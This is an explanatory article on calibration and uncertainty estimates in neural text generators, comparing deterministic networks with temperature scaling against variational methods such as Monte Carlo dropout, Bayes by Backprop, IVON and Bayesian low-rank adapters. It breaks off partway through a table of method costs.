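# Variational and Deterministic Neural Text Generators: Calibration and the Value of Uncertainty Estimates

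## What it means for a text generator's confidence to be calibrated

A neural text generator, such as a translation system, summarizer or chatbot, is a network that takes text as input and produces new text one small piece at a time. Someone who uses one to translate a contract clause or look up a country's capital wants some idea of how likely the output is to be wrong. The network assigns a probability to everything it produces, but that probability may not be a reliable guide to whether the output is correct.

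A deterministic neural text generator has a single fixed set of weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. A variational one has an approximate probability distribution over weights, from which a user can draw several networks and compare them. Variational generators usually take more computation to run. The argument for using them is that their probabilities are better, or that disagreement between the drawn networks exposes errors. Judging that argument requires a definition of "better" for the probability of a text, and an understanding of what a deterministic network can already do with little computation.

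### From next-token probabilities to a finished text

A generator works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network computes one score, the logit $z_k$, for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Each of these next-token probabilities depends on the input $x$ and on all the tokens so far. The probability of a complete output $y$ with $L$ tokens is their product:

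$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

Generating text also requires a method for choosing tokens. Greedy choice takes the most probable token at every step, which doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.6 or "It" with probability 0.4, and the best continuations have probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. Greedy choice starts with "The" and produces a text with probability 0.30, while the best text starting with "It" has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping the $k$ most probable partial texts at each step, and with $k = 2$ it would find the better text here. Word sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, often after an adjustment that favours the likelier tokens.

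A network with fixed weights is deterministic in the sense that it always computes the same probabilities for the same input and preceding tokens (up to numerical noise). Its texts can still vary because decoding can involve random choices. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, give the example of a question about the capital of Scotland, which the same model might answer with "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh.", "It is Edinburgh." or even "Glasgow" purely because of these choices. Varied outputs therefore aren't evidence of weight sampling, and if an experiment introduces weight sampling and word sampling together, we can't tell which of them helped.

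### Two properties that come apart

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition of calibration. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The network is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Of a hundred predictions with confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. Ranking ability is something else: it is the tendency of right outputs to receive higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the numerical values. (Much of the literature uses the word "discrimination" for this.)

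Suppose a model gives ten answers and six are right. If model A assigns confidence 0.6 to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help a user find the four errors. Model B assigns 0.99 to each right answer and 0.90 to each wrong one. It ranks the answers perfectly, since a threshold of 0.95 separates right from wrong, but its mean confidence is 0.954 and its accuracy is only 0.6. A user who relied on these scores to estimate the number of errors would expect about half an error in ten answers, when there are actually four.

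Model B's fault is much easier to repair than model A's. With some labelled examples, one could map 0.99 to 1 and 0.90 to 0, and the resulting confidence would be both calibrated and perfectly ranked. No such mapping helps model A, because its confidence is constant and any function of a constant is also constant. This difference matters when a method's main advertised gain is in calibration.

### Four measures

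Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Binned calibration error is low when confidence closely matches accuracy, whether or not the confidences distinguish one answer from another. Its value also depends somewhat on the bins. Model B scores 0.366 with fifteen equal bins, which separate its two confidence levels, and 0.354 with five, which combine them.

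Negative log-likelihood is the sum, or often the average, of $-\log \hat{\pi}(y_i \mid x_i)$, where $\hat{\pi}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the network gave to the outcome that occurred. It rewards both calibration and informativeness, and it penalizes confident errors heavily. Only the true conditional distribution minimizes its expected value. It is also the usual training loss, but training with it does not always produce a calibrated network. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier, its test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its negative log-likelihood on the same test images got worse.

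A retention curve plots the quality of the outputs that remain as a user drops the most uncertain ones first. It rewards a score that puts bad outputs at the front of the queue, and it also rewards having fewer bad outputs to begin with. *CUSP* (2026), a paper on systems of several cooperating models, traces the curve for outputs that are simply right or wrong. Sort the $B$ outputs from most to least uncertain, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th output is right and 0 if it is wrong. Once the user has dropped the first $k$, the accuracy of the rest is

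$$A_k = \frac{c_{k+1} + c_{k+2} + \dots + c_B}{B-k}$$

For model B the values run 0.60, 0.67, 0.75, 0.86 and 1. The area under the curve summarizes them in one number, but a more accurate model can have a larger area despite a worse uncertainty score. *Shifts* (2021), a benchmark for data that differ from the training data, makes the same point about its own variant, in which the true answer replaces each rejected output. One remedy is the prediction-rejection ratio, the main measure in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025). It divides the area that a score gains over random rejection by the area that a perfect ordering would gain.

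The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on how the confidences rank the outputs. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Model B gives the correct answer the higher confidence in all 24, so its AUROC is 1. Model A has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

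| | Mean confidence | ECE (15 bins) | Negative log-likelihood per answer | Area under retention curve | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (always 0.6) | 0.600 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.540 | 0.5 |
| Model B (0.99 or 0.90) | 0.954 | 0.366 | 0.927 | 0.807 | 1 |
| Model B after temperature scaling | 0.737 | 0.387 | 0.565 | 0.807 | 1 |

With ten answers and the formula above, the retention area can't exceed 0.9. In the log-likelihood column, the two possible outcomes are "right" and "wrong". A study that reported only the second and third columns would rank the useless model above the untreated useful one.

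### Temperature scaling

The last row of the table shows the effect of the simplest known repair. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The user picks the $T$ with the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out labelled data, which takes a fraction of a second and does not change the model's weights. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, this adjustment cut the ECE of the 110-layer image classifier from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a news-article classifier from 8.02% to 4.11%. It gave no useful improvement on one text dataset where the ECE was already below 1%.

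Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the top-ranked option and the accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only method with this guarantee among those that apply a linear map to the logits. They also warn that if the held-out set contains no errors, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the network fully confident in every prediction.

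When each question has two options, temperature scaling preserves the order of confidences across different predictions, because each confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits and scaling every gap by the same factor can't reorder them. If model B's questions each have two options, the best temperature on those ten answers is about 3.4. It lowers 0.99 to 0.79 and 0.90 to 0.65, which keeps the ranking and improves the log-likelihood a lot. But the ECE rises a little, because the right answers are now underconfident and no temperature can lower the confidence in the preferred option below 0.5.

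With three or more options, changing the temperature can change which of two predictions is more confident. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with the logits $(-2, -3, -3)$ and $(0, -0.1, -3)$. The first prediction is more confident at $T = 1$ (0.576 to 0.512), but the second is more confident at $T = 3$ (0.428 to 0.411). They argue that such crossings need finely tuned logits, and in their tests on image classifiers, temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left selective performance (how well the classifier does when it may decline to answer) largely unchanged. Deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, improved selective performance the most because averaging reorders predictions. Temperature scaling is even less certain to preserve the ranking of whole texts, because a text's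 probability is a product over many tokens, each with its own rescaled denominator.

Other recalibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), it calibrated best overall but lowered AUROC in most cases, presumably because confidences limited to ten or so distinct values are often tied.

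A lower ECE than an untreated deterministic network is weak evidence for a variational one, because temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, could probably have closed much of the gap. The variational network should be compared with the deterministic one after temperature scaling. A gain in ranking would be stronger evidence, but ranking can also be improved without a distribution over weights. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers per question from each of three reasoning models and used the share that agreed with the majority as the confidence. On mathematics tasks this reached an average AUROC of 0.79 with eight samples. Combining agreement with the confidence that the models stated in words reached 0.84 with only two. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed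 the training objective to score the answer probabilities themselves, where standard training rewards only correct answers. With temperature scaling applied to both arms of the comparison and the threshold chosen in hindsight, a user of the new models could accept 12 to 38 percentage points more of the answers to a hard multiple-choice test at an error rate of 20%.

"Temperature" is also the name of a decoding setting that users raise or lower to make sampled text more or less varied. The formula is the same, but there is no reason to expect a temperature chosen for livelier prose to give calibrated probabilities.

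### Why text is harder than classification

All of the definitions above assume that each prediction is simply right or wrong. That suits an image classifier, which has one correct label for each image, but a sentence can have many acceptable translations. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found that the sentence "(The President cut off the speaker)" occurs almost 800 times in their training data, with 36 different French translations. A perfect model would have to split its probability among them, so a low probability for any one translation would reflect the fact that many translations are acceptable and would not imply an error.

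In practice, text generators spread their probability over a very large number of outputs. When Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per sentence from an English–French system, the samples together covered only 24.9% of the probability. Professional translators preferred this system's output to the human reference slightly more often than the reverse (46.4% against 42.0%). Even excellent translations rarely match the reference word for word, so checking whether the most probable output does would not work as a test of correctness.

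Researchers use looser comparisons instead, which introduce other errors. BLEU, long the standard score for translation, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference. Ott and colleagues show a valid French translation that scores badly because it uses a masculine synonym for "election", which changes the endings of several later words. Some of a system's most probable outputs can also be worthless. In 1% to 2% of the training pairs, the "translation" was just a copy of the English source. The trained system was unlikely to start copying, but after about three copied words it was almost certain to continue. A wide beam search finds these copies and ranks them among the most probable outputs.

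Calibration also depends on what the confidence refers to. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns whether the answer is right, regardless of wording. By their summary, language models are somewhat well calibrated in both senses after pretraining, but reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning put this at risk. Good calibration at one level doesn't guarantee it at another. Ott and colleagues added up the probabilities of 200 beam-search translations per sentence and found the system well calibrated by this test, since the total matched how often the human reference was among them. But two random samples from the same system resembled each other much less than two human translations did (28.6 BLEU against 44.5), so the system was spreading its probability too widely over individual sentences.

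A summary can be mostly accurate, and a translation can be clumsy but usable. ECE and AUROC require each output to be labeled correct or incorrect, so the experimenter has to pick a quality threshold, which can affect the results. Retention curves and the prediction-rejection ratio can use graded quality scores directly, which is a good reason to prefer them for translation and summarization.

### How output length can pass for insight

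A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each at most 1, so longer texts almost automatically get lower probabilities. Five tokens with probability 0.95 each give 0.77, and twenty give 0.36. The usual correction is to average over tokens, which appears to overcorrect. Vashurin and colleagues tested this on outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Uncertainty based on the raw sequence probability rose with length, while per-token uncertainty fell. Translation quality hardly depended on length, so for translation both trends are almost entirely distortion.

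The effect of length on sequence probability only adds noise when the measure of correctness is sound, but it biases the evaluation when that measure also depends on length. ROUGE-L, a common choice, looks for the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "Edinburgh", the answer "Edinburgh" scores 1. The answer "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" shares only one of its six words with the reference, so its F1 score is 2/7, or about 0.29. This is below the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 that several studies have used, so the evaluation marks a correct answer as wrong. Because the longer answer also tends to have a lower sequence probability, the evaluation credits the uncertainty score with detecting an error, and it would give a simple word count the same credit.

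Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analysed how errors in the correctness measure affect comparisons of uncertainty methods. If the errors are independent of the uncertainty score, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the ranking of methods unchanged in expectation, as long as the measure is right more often than wrong. If the errors and the score share a bias, the measure favours some methods over others, and more data won't correct this. They also tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four question-answering datasets, using seven correctness measures. Output length looked competitive under the word-overlap measures but came last when another language model judged the answers. Language-model judges also agreed best with human annotators on a random sample of 450 answers.

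*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports similar distortions. On one set of questions, Mistral 7B's average per-token score had an AUROC of 0.85 when ROUGE graded the answers and 0.58 when a language-model judge did. The AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning among sampled answers, fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73. The study's human check covers 200 answers and deliberately includes cases where ROUGE and the judge conflicted, so it probably overstates how badly ROUGE does on ordinary answers. The study also finds that simple length statistics can rival semantic entropy, a more favorable result for length than Santilli and colleagues report. The results may differ partly because the study's statistics include the standard deviation of answer length, which looks like a crude measure of disagreement between samples, whereas Santilli and colleagues used the length of a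 single answer.

Length can sometimes be informative about quality, though. Vashurin and colleagues found that longer solutions to grade-school mathematics problems were more often wrong, plausibly because harder problems need more steps, and that longer one-sentence news summaries were slightly better. Their correction fits a straight line of uncertainty against length and keeps only the residual. For tasks like these two, it then adds back the part of the trend that quality labels support. Sampling weights does not by itself remove the effect of length. A disagreement score that sums differences over tokens will tend to grow with length whether or not the text is wrong, so a variational method can appear to beat a deterministic one simply because the correctness measure favours shorter outputs.

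## How variational methods turn one trained network into many

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, although many other settings fit the training data about as well. Networks with these other weights may give the same answers on familiar inputs but different ones elsewhere, which a user with only one network can't see. Bayesian methods instead weigh every possible setting by how well it fits the data and how plausible it was before training.

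### Bayes' rule for weights

Let $w$ stand for all the weights of a network and $\mathcal{D}$ for its training data. The prior $p(w)$ expresses which weights are plausible before training. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training outputs. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

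$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}, \qquad p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

The prediction for a new input $x$ is then an average over all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes this average as an ensemble of infinitely many networks. Nobody can compute either integral for a network of practical size. The output depends on the weights through many nonlinear steps, so no formula for the integrals exists. Brute force is also impractical, because trying ten values for each of only 100 weights would take $10^{100}$ evaluations, and language models have billions of weights.

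The practical substitute is to draw $K$ sets of weights from some manageable distribution $q(w)$ that resembles the posterior, and to average their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, w_k), \qquad w_k \sim q(w)$$

For text, each draw has to stay fixed for the whole sequence, as Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals (2017) note in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*. Suppose one drawn network gives both tokens of a two-token text probability 0.9, and another gives both 0.1. The average probability of the text is $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41$. Averaging the next-token probabilities at each step and then multiplying gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, because it leaves out the evidence that the first token provides for the first network. Stepwise averaging is convenient because it produces a single text, but it isn't the Bayesian average over texts.

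### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions and looks for the member $q(w)$ closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Writing $\mathbb{E}_q$ for an average over weights drawn from $q$, and substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior, gives

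$$\begin{aligned}\text{KL}[q(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})] &= \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid \mathcal{D})] \\ &= \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)] + \log p(\mathcal{D})\end{aligned}$$

Rearranging the terms gives

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)] - \text{KL}[q(w) \,\|\, p(w)]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \text{KL}[q(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})]$$

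The last term is never negative, so the bracketed part is a lower bound on $\log p(\mathcal{D})$, the log of the "evidence". Since the left side is the same for every $q$, raising this bound lowers the last term by the same amount, which brings $q$ closer to the posterior. The optimization doesn't require computing the intractable $p(\mathcal{D})$.

The first term of the bound is high if networks drawn from $q$ fit the training data. Maximizing this term alone would shrink $q$ to a single point at the best-fitting weights. The second term penalizes $q$ for departing from the prior, which includes becoming too narrow. Only the first term is a sum over training examples, so the data count for more as the dataset grows, and $q$ should narrow. This gives a useful check on any method that claims to approximate a posterior, because doubling the data should reduce the spread.

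The divergence heavily penalizes a $q$ that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly penalizes one that misses part of the posterior. Variational methods therefore tend to understate uncertainty.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's units to zero at every training step, which reduces overfitting. Users normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The user runs the same input through the network $T$ times, dropping a new random set of units each time, then averages the outputs and treats their spread as model uncertainty. This requires no change to training, so it works on any network already trained with dropout.

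In the variational reading, if $M_i$ is the trained weight matrix of layer $i$, each run uses

$$W_i = M_i \,\text{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

so that column $j$ of the matrix disappears whenever $z_{ij} = 0$. Here $p_i$ is the probability of keeping a unit, and the dropout rate is $1 - p_i$. The resulting distribution over matrices is $q$. Gal and Ghahramani show that the ordinary dropout loss, with a penalty on large weights (weight decay), approximates the negative evidence lower bound for a deep Gaussian process, a layered probabilistic model of functions. On this account, people who trained with dropout had been doing variational inference without knowing it. The same two researchers applied the method to language modelling in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015).

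The main objection is that a fixed dropout rate fails the check on dataset size. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimizes an average loss, the average over a duplicated dataset is the same, and the masks never depended on the data in the first place. (Gal and Ghahramani's derivation does call for less weight decay as the dataset grows. That changes the trained weights a little but leaves the dropout rate alone.)

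*Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) works through a simple network with $K$ units, all of whose weights converge to the same value. If the average output matches the target mean $\bar{y}$ and $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, the variance of the output is

$$\frac{\bar{y}^2 (1-p)}{pK}$$

With a dropout rate of 0.1 and 100 units, the standard deviation is about 3% of $\bar{y}$, whether the network was trained on ten examples or ten million. It also doubles if the predicted quantity doubles, even though that change is unrelated to how much the network has learned.

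Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, add that MC dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of networks. In a regression with ten weights, the dropout masks allowed $2^{10} = 1024$ functions, and the true function had probability zero because it was not among them. This seems less damaging when MC dropout is compared with a deep ensemble, which also consists of a handful of networks. The more serious criticism is that the data determine only the trained weights, while the masks determine where the other networks lie.

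Users tune the dropout rate, and the choice matters. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) found that a rate of 0.1 worked best for small images but did badly for a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, where the experimenters used 0.05.

Learning the dropout rate partly solves this problem. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) replaces the on-or-off masks with a smooth approximation so that gradients can adjust the rate, and *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) does something similar with continuous noise. A learned rate can fall as the data term of the bound grows, but the prior still has a lot of influence. In *Generating Diverse Translation from Model Distribution with Dropout*, Wu, Feng and Shao (2020) learned dropout rates for a trained Chinese–English translation system and then drew several translators from it. As they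 raised the square of one constant in the prior from 10 to 10,000, the BLEU score of the translations fell from 42.2 to 32.7, and the BLEU similarity between different translators' outputs fell from 69.8 to 38.0. Measured disagreement between these translators would therefore depend heavily on that constant.

### Gaussian posteriors with independent weights

Bayes by Backprop, the method of Blundell and colleagues, gives each weight its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$, where the formula keeps $\sigma$ positive for any $\rho$. Each training step goes as follows:

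1. Draw standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and set $w = \mu + \sigma \epsilon$.
2. Run a small batch of data through the network with these weights and compute the negative evidence lower bound. With $M$ batches in the dataset, each batch carries $1/M$ of the KL term.
3. Compute the gradient for $w$ by ordinary backpropagation, and use the chain rule to turn it into gradients for $\mu$ and $\rho$.
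4. Update $\mu$ and $\rho$.

All the randomness is in $\epsilon$, which has no parameters, so gradients can pass through the sampling step. The method doubles the number of parameters, as the tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also notes.

Fortunato and colleagues adapted it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and use the same weights at each step. They draw the weights once per batch of sequences and count the KL penalty once per weight, however many times the network uses that weight.

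Treating the weights as independent makes the understatement of uncertainty worse. If two weights each have posterior variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the closest independent Gaussian (in the KL sense above) gives each a variance of only 0.19, because a wider one would put too much probability outside the narrow diagonal band where the posterior is concentrated. A full covariance matrix would fix this, but its number of entries is the square of the number of weights.

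Bayes by Backprop also did not keep up as networks grew. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, address this with an optimizer called Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q[\bar{\ell}(w)] + \text{KL}[q(w) \,\|\, p(w)]$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss per training example. If $\bar{\ell}$ is the average negative log-likelihood and $\lambda$ equals the number of examples $N$, this is the negative evidence lower bound.

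IVON closely resembles Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. At each step it draws $w$ from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ and computes the gradient $\hat{g}$ at the drawn weights. It then estimates the curvature of the loss for each weight:

$$\hat{h} = \hat{g} \cdot \frac{w - m}{\sigma^2}$$

To see why this works, take the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, which has curvature $a$. At $w = m + \sigma\epsilon$ the gradient is $a(m + \sigma\epsilon)$, so $\hat{h} = a m\epsilon/\sigma + a\epsilon^2$. The first part averages to zero over draws and the second to $a$. IVON smooths these noisy estimates into a running value $h$, with a correction that keeps it positive. It moves the mean against the smoothed gradient, taking smaller steps where the curvature is higher, and sets the variance of each weight to

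$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda (h + \delta)}$$

A weight with high $h$ gets a small variance, because small changes to it would raise the loss a lot. The constant $\delta$ is the strength of weight decay and acts as the prior. It keeps the variance finite for weights that barely affect the loss.

The role of $\lambda$ is easiest to see by asking which $q$ would be best if it didn't have to be Gaussian. The prior that corresponds to $\delta$ has variance $1/(\lambda\delta)$, and the answer is

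$$q(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\lambda\left[\bar{\ell}(w) + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\|w\|^2\right]\right)$$

In physics, the same formula describes a system at inverse temperature $\lambda$ whose energy is the bracketed term. Setting $\lambda = N$ gives the posterior, while $\lambda = 10N$ gives the posterior raised to the tenth power, a "colder" distribution concentrated around the best weights. For a weight with $h + \delta = 0.01$ and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.1 at $\lambda = N$ and 0.03 at $\lambda = 10N$. This temperature changes how far apart the sampled networks are, and is separate from the temperature that rescales logits.

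Unlike fixed-rate dropout, IVON passes the check on dataset size. Duplicating the data leaves $\bar{\ell}$ and $h$ unchanged but doubles $N$, so at $\lambda = N$ and fixed $\delta$ the variance halves. Users don't always set $\lambda = N$, however. Shen and colleagues make an exception for fine-tuning on small datasets, and a later paper on IVON recommends the smallest $\lambda$ at which training remains stable. In such cases, the data determine which weights vary more than others, but the overall amount of variation is partly a tuning choice.

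Estimating the variance takes almost no extra compute, because Adam already keeps a similar running quantity to scale its steps. An earlier method related to IVON, from *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, roughly doubled the compute needed for training because it had to square the gradient of each example separately. Shen and colleagues used IVON to train language models of up to 773 million parameters from scratch, on about 50 billion tokens, with nearly the same compute as AdamW, the common variant of Adam.

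A user can also ignore the variance and run the network once with the mean weights $m$, which gives a deterministic network produced by variational training. If this network beats one trained with AdamW, the gain comes from the training. Only a further gain from averaging over several draws is evidence that weight sampling helps. A comparison of IVON with AdamW should therefore include both the mean-weight network and the average over draws.

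### Posteriors over adapters only

Most users adapt an existing language model and never train one from scratch. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. A distribution over so few entries takes little memory and compute, but it covers much less of the model because all the drawn networks share the same pretrained weights. The draws capture only the part of the uncertainty about those weights that the adapter can represent.

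*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) puts independent Gaussians on the entries of $A$ and keeps $B$ deterministic. LoRA starts with $B = 0$, so the model at first behaves exactly like the pretrained model. Noise in both matrices would disturb this starting point and make early training unstable. Because all draws share the same $B$, the entries of the full matrix $W$ are correlated, which avoids one weakness of independent Gaussians. However, the draws can differ only in the directions that $B$ allows, which at rank 8 span at most 8 of the 4096 dimensions of the layer's output.

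BLoB otherwise follows Bayes by Backprop, but it computes the standard deviation with a different formula to speed up convergence and uses random sign flips to give each example in a batch its own noise. It draws one sample of the weights per training step and averages predictions over ten samples. These changes appear to matter, since plain Bayes by Backprop did poorly when Wang and colleagues applied it to $A$ with a library's default settings. Accuracy on a small two-option reasoning task was 56.5%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, and varied widely between runs. Better settings might have narrowed that gap.

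Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, replace AdamW with IVON and learn a variance for every entry of both $A$ and $B$. In their timing test, drawing weights and updating them took 2.8 milliseconds per step, compared with 316 for the rest of the step. At test time they can multiply all variances by a factor $\tau$ between 0 (the mean alone) and 1 (the learned spread). Larger values generally improved the log-likelihood but lowered accuracy somewhat. They acknowledge that the distribution over $W$ isn't Gaussian, because it involves the product of two Gaussian matrices.

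Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, start from sparse Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its sparse version summarizes the distribution by a small set of "inducing" variables. In one version for weight matrices, a small random matrix $U$ determines the average of a large one:

$$\mathbb{E}[W \mid U] = T_r\, U\, T_c$$

The tall matrix $T_r$ and the wide matrix $T_c$, which have a random core between them, resemble the $B$ and $A$ of an adapter. Lin and colleagues call this a shared functional form but do not claim algebraic equivalence. Their method gives $A$ and $B$ each an inducing matrix and passes Gaussian samples of these matrices through a learned invertible transformation (a normalizing flow), so the posterior need not be Gaussian.

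The bound for Bayesian-LoRA has three terms. One measures fit to the data, one keeps the inducing matrices close to their prior, and one controls the extra noise in $A$ and $B$ once $U$ is known. If that noise has $s$ times its standard deviation under the prior, the third term adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(s^2 - 1 - 2\log s)$ per entry. Ordinary LoRA is the limit in which each $U$ is a single point and $s$ goes to zero. The penalty becomes infinite in that limit, so training by this bound can't produce a fully deterministic adapter. This relation to LoRA does not by itself show that the learned spread is accurate. The method adds about 0.42 million parameters and takes about 1.2 times as long to train as LoRA.

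Other variants make different parts of the adapter random. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) switches whole ranks on and off with learned masks. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (Xiang, Li and Lu, 2026) makes only the last layer random, so the compute-heavy layers below it run only once per next-token prediction. This saves less computation if each sampled network writes its own text, because the lower layers must then process every text separately.

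### Rivals that do not optimize the bound

The Laplace approximation also produces a Gaussian, but only after ordinary training has finished. It takes the trained weights $\hat{w}$ as the peak of the posterior and approximates the log posterior around them by a quadratic:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat{w}, H^{-1})$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at $\hat{w}$. For a million weights $H$ would have $10^{12}$ entries, so users keep only its diagonal or build it from smaller matrices. Estimating it takes an extra pass through the data. The method can't move the mean, and its result depends on where training happened to stop, whereas IVON adjusts mean and variance together and measures curvature over a region.

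The members of a deep ensemble start training from different random weights, so they can reach quite different solutions, unlike draws from a single Gaussian. Each member needs a full training run and a full set of weights, but adapters make both much smaller. Wang and colleagues trained three adapters for their comparison and averaged their logits. An ensemble also has no explicit prior, which Osband and colleagues show can be a problem. If every training target is zero, all members may learn to predict zero everywhere, and their predictions will match even on inputs unlike any in the data. Adding a different fixed random function to each member prevents this.

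An option that takes less compute is to save checkpoints from the late stages of a single training run. One can average their weights into one deterministic network, or use a method called SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights and samples networks from it. The spread of the samples depends on how much the optimizer moves the weights late in training, which in turn depends on settings such as the learning rate.

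### Models with fixed weights that are also called variational

Some recent models use an evidence lower bound without a distribution over weights. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) makes hidden units random. Each unit draws its state from a Gaussian whose mean and variance it computes from its current input. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The method makes the router's scores random, averages the resulting routing probabilities over several draws and then picks the experts, which adds less than 1% to the computation.

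Blundell and colleagues explain that randomness in hidden units expresses uncertainty about a particular observation, while randomness in weights expresses uncertainty about which network is appropriate. More data should narrow the posterior over weights, but a hidden unit may need to stay random however much data there is, for instance when a story can continue in many ways. Results for models with random hidden units are therefore weak evidence about weight sampling. *BaLoRA* (2026) is a borderline case because it adds noise to adapter weights but varies the amount with the input.

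### What each method costs

In the table, $K$ is the number of weight draws, often ten for adapters, and $M$ is the number of networks in an ensemble. Running the draws in parallel saves time but not computation. All the Gaussian methods can also use a single pass with their mean weights, but this removes disagreement between draws as a signal.

| Method | Training cost | Memory for parameters | Forward passes per output |
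|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | One run | One set of weights | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run with dropout | One set | $K$ |
| Bayes by Backprop | One run, often slow to converge | Two sets (means and deviations) | $K$ |
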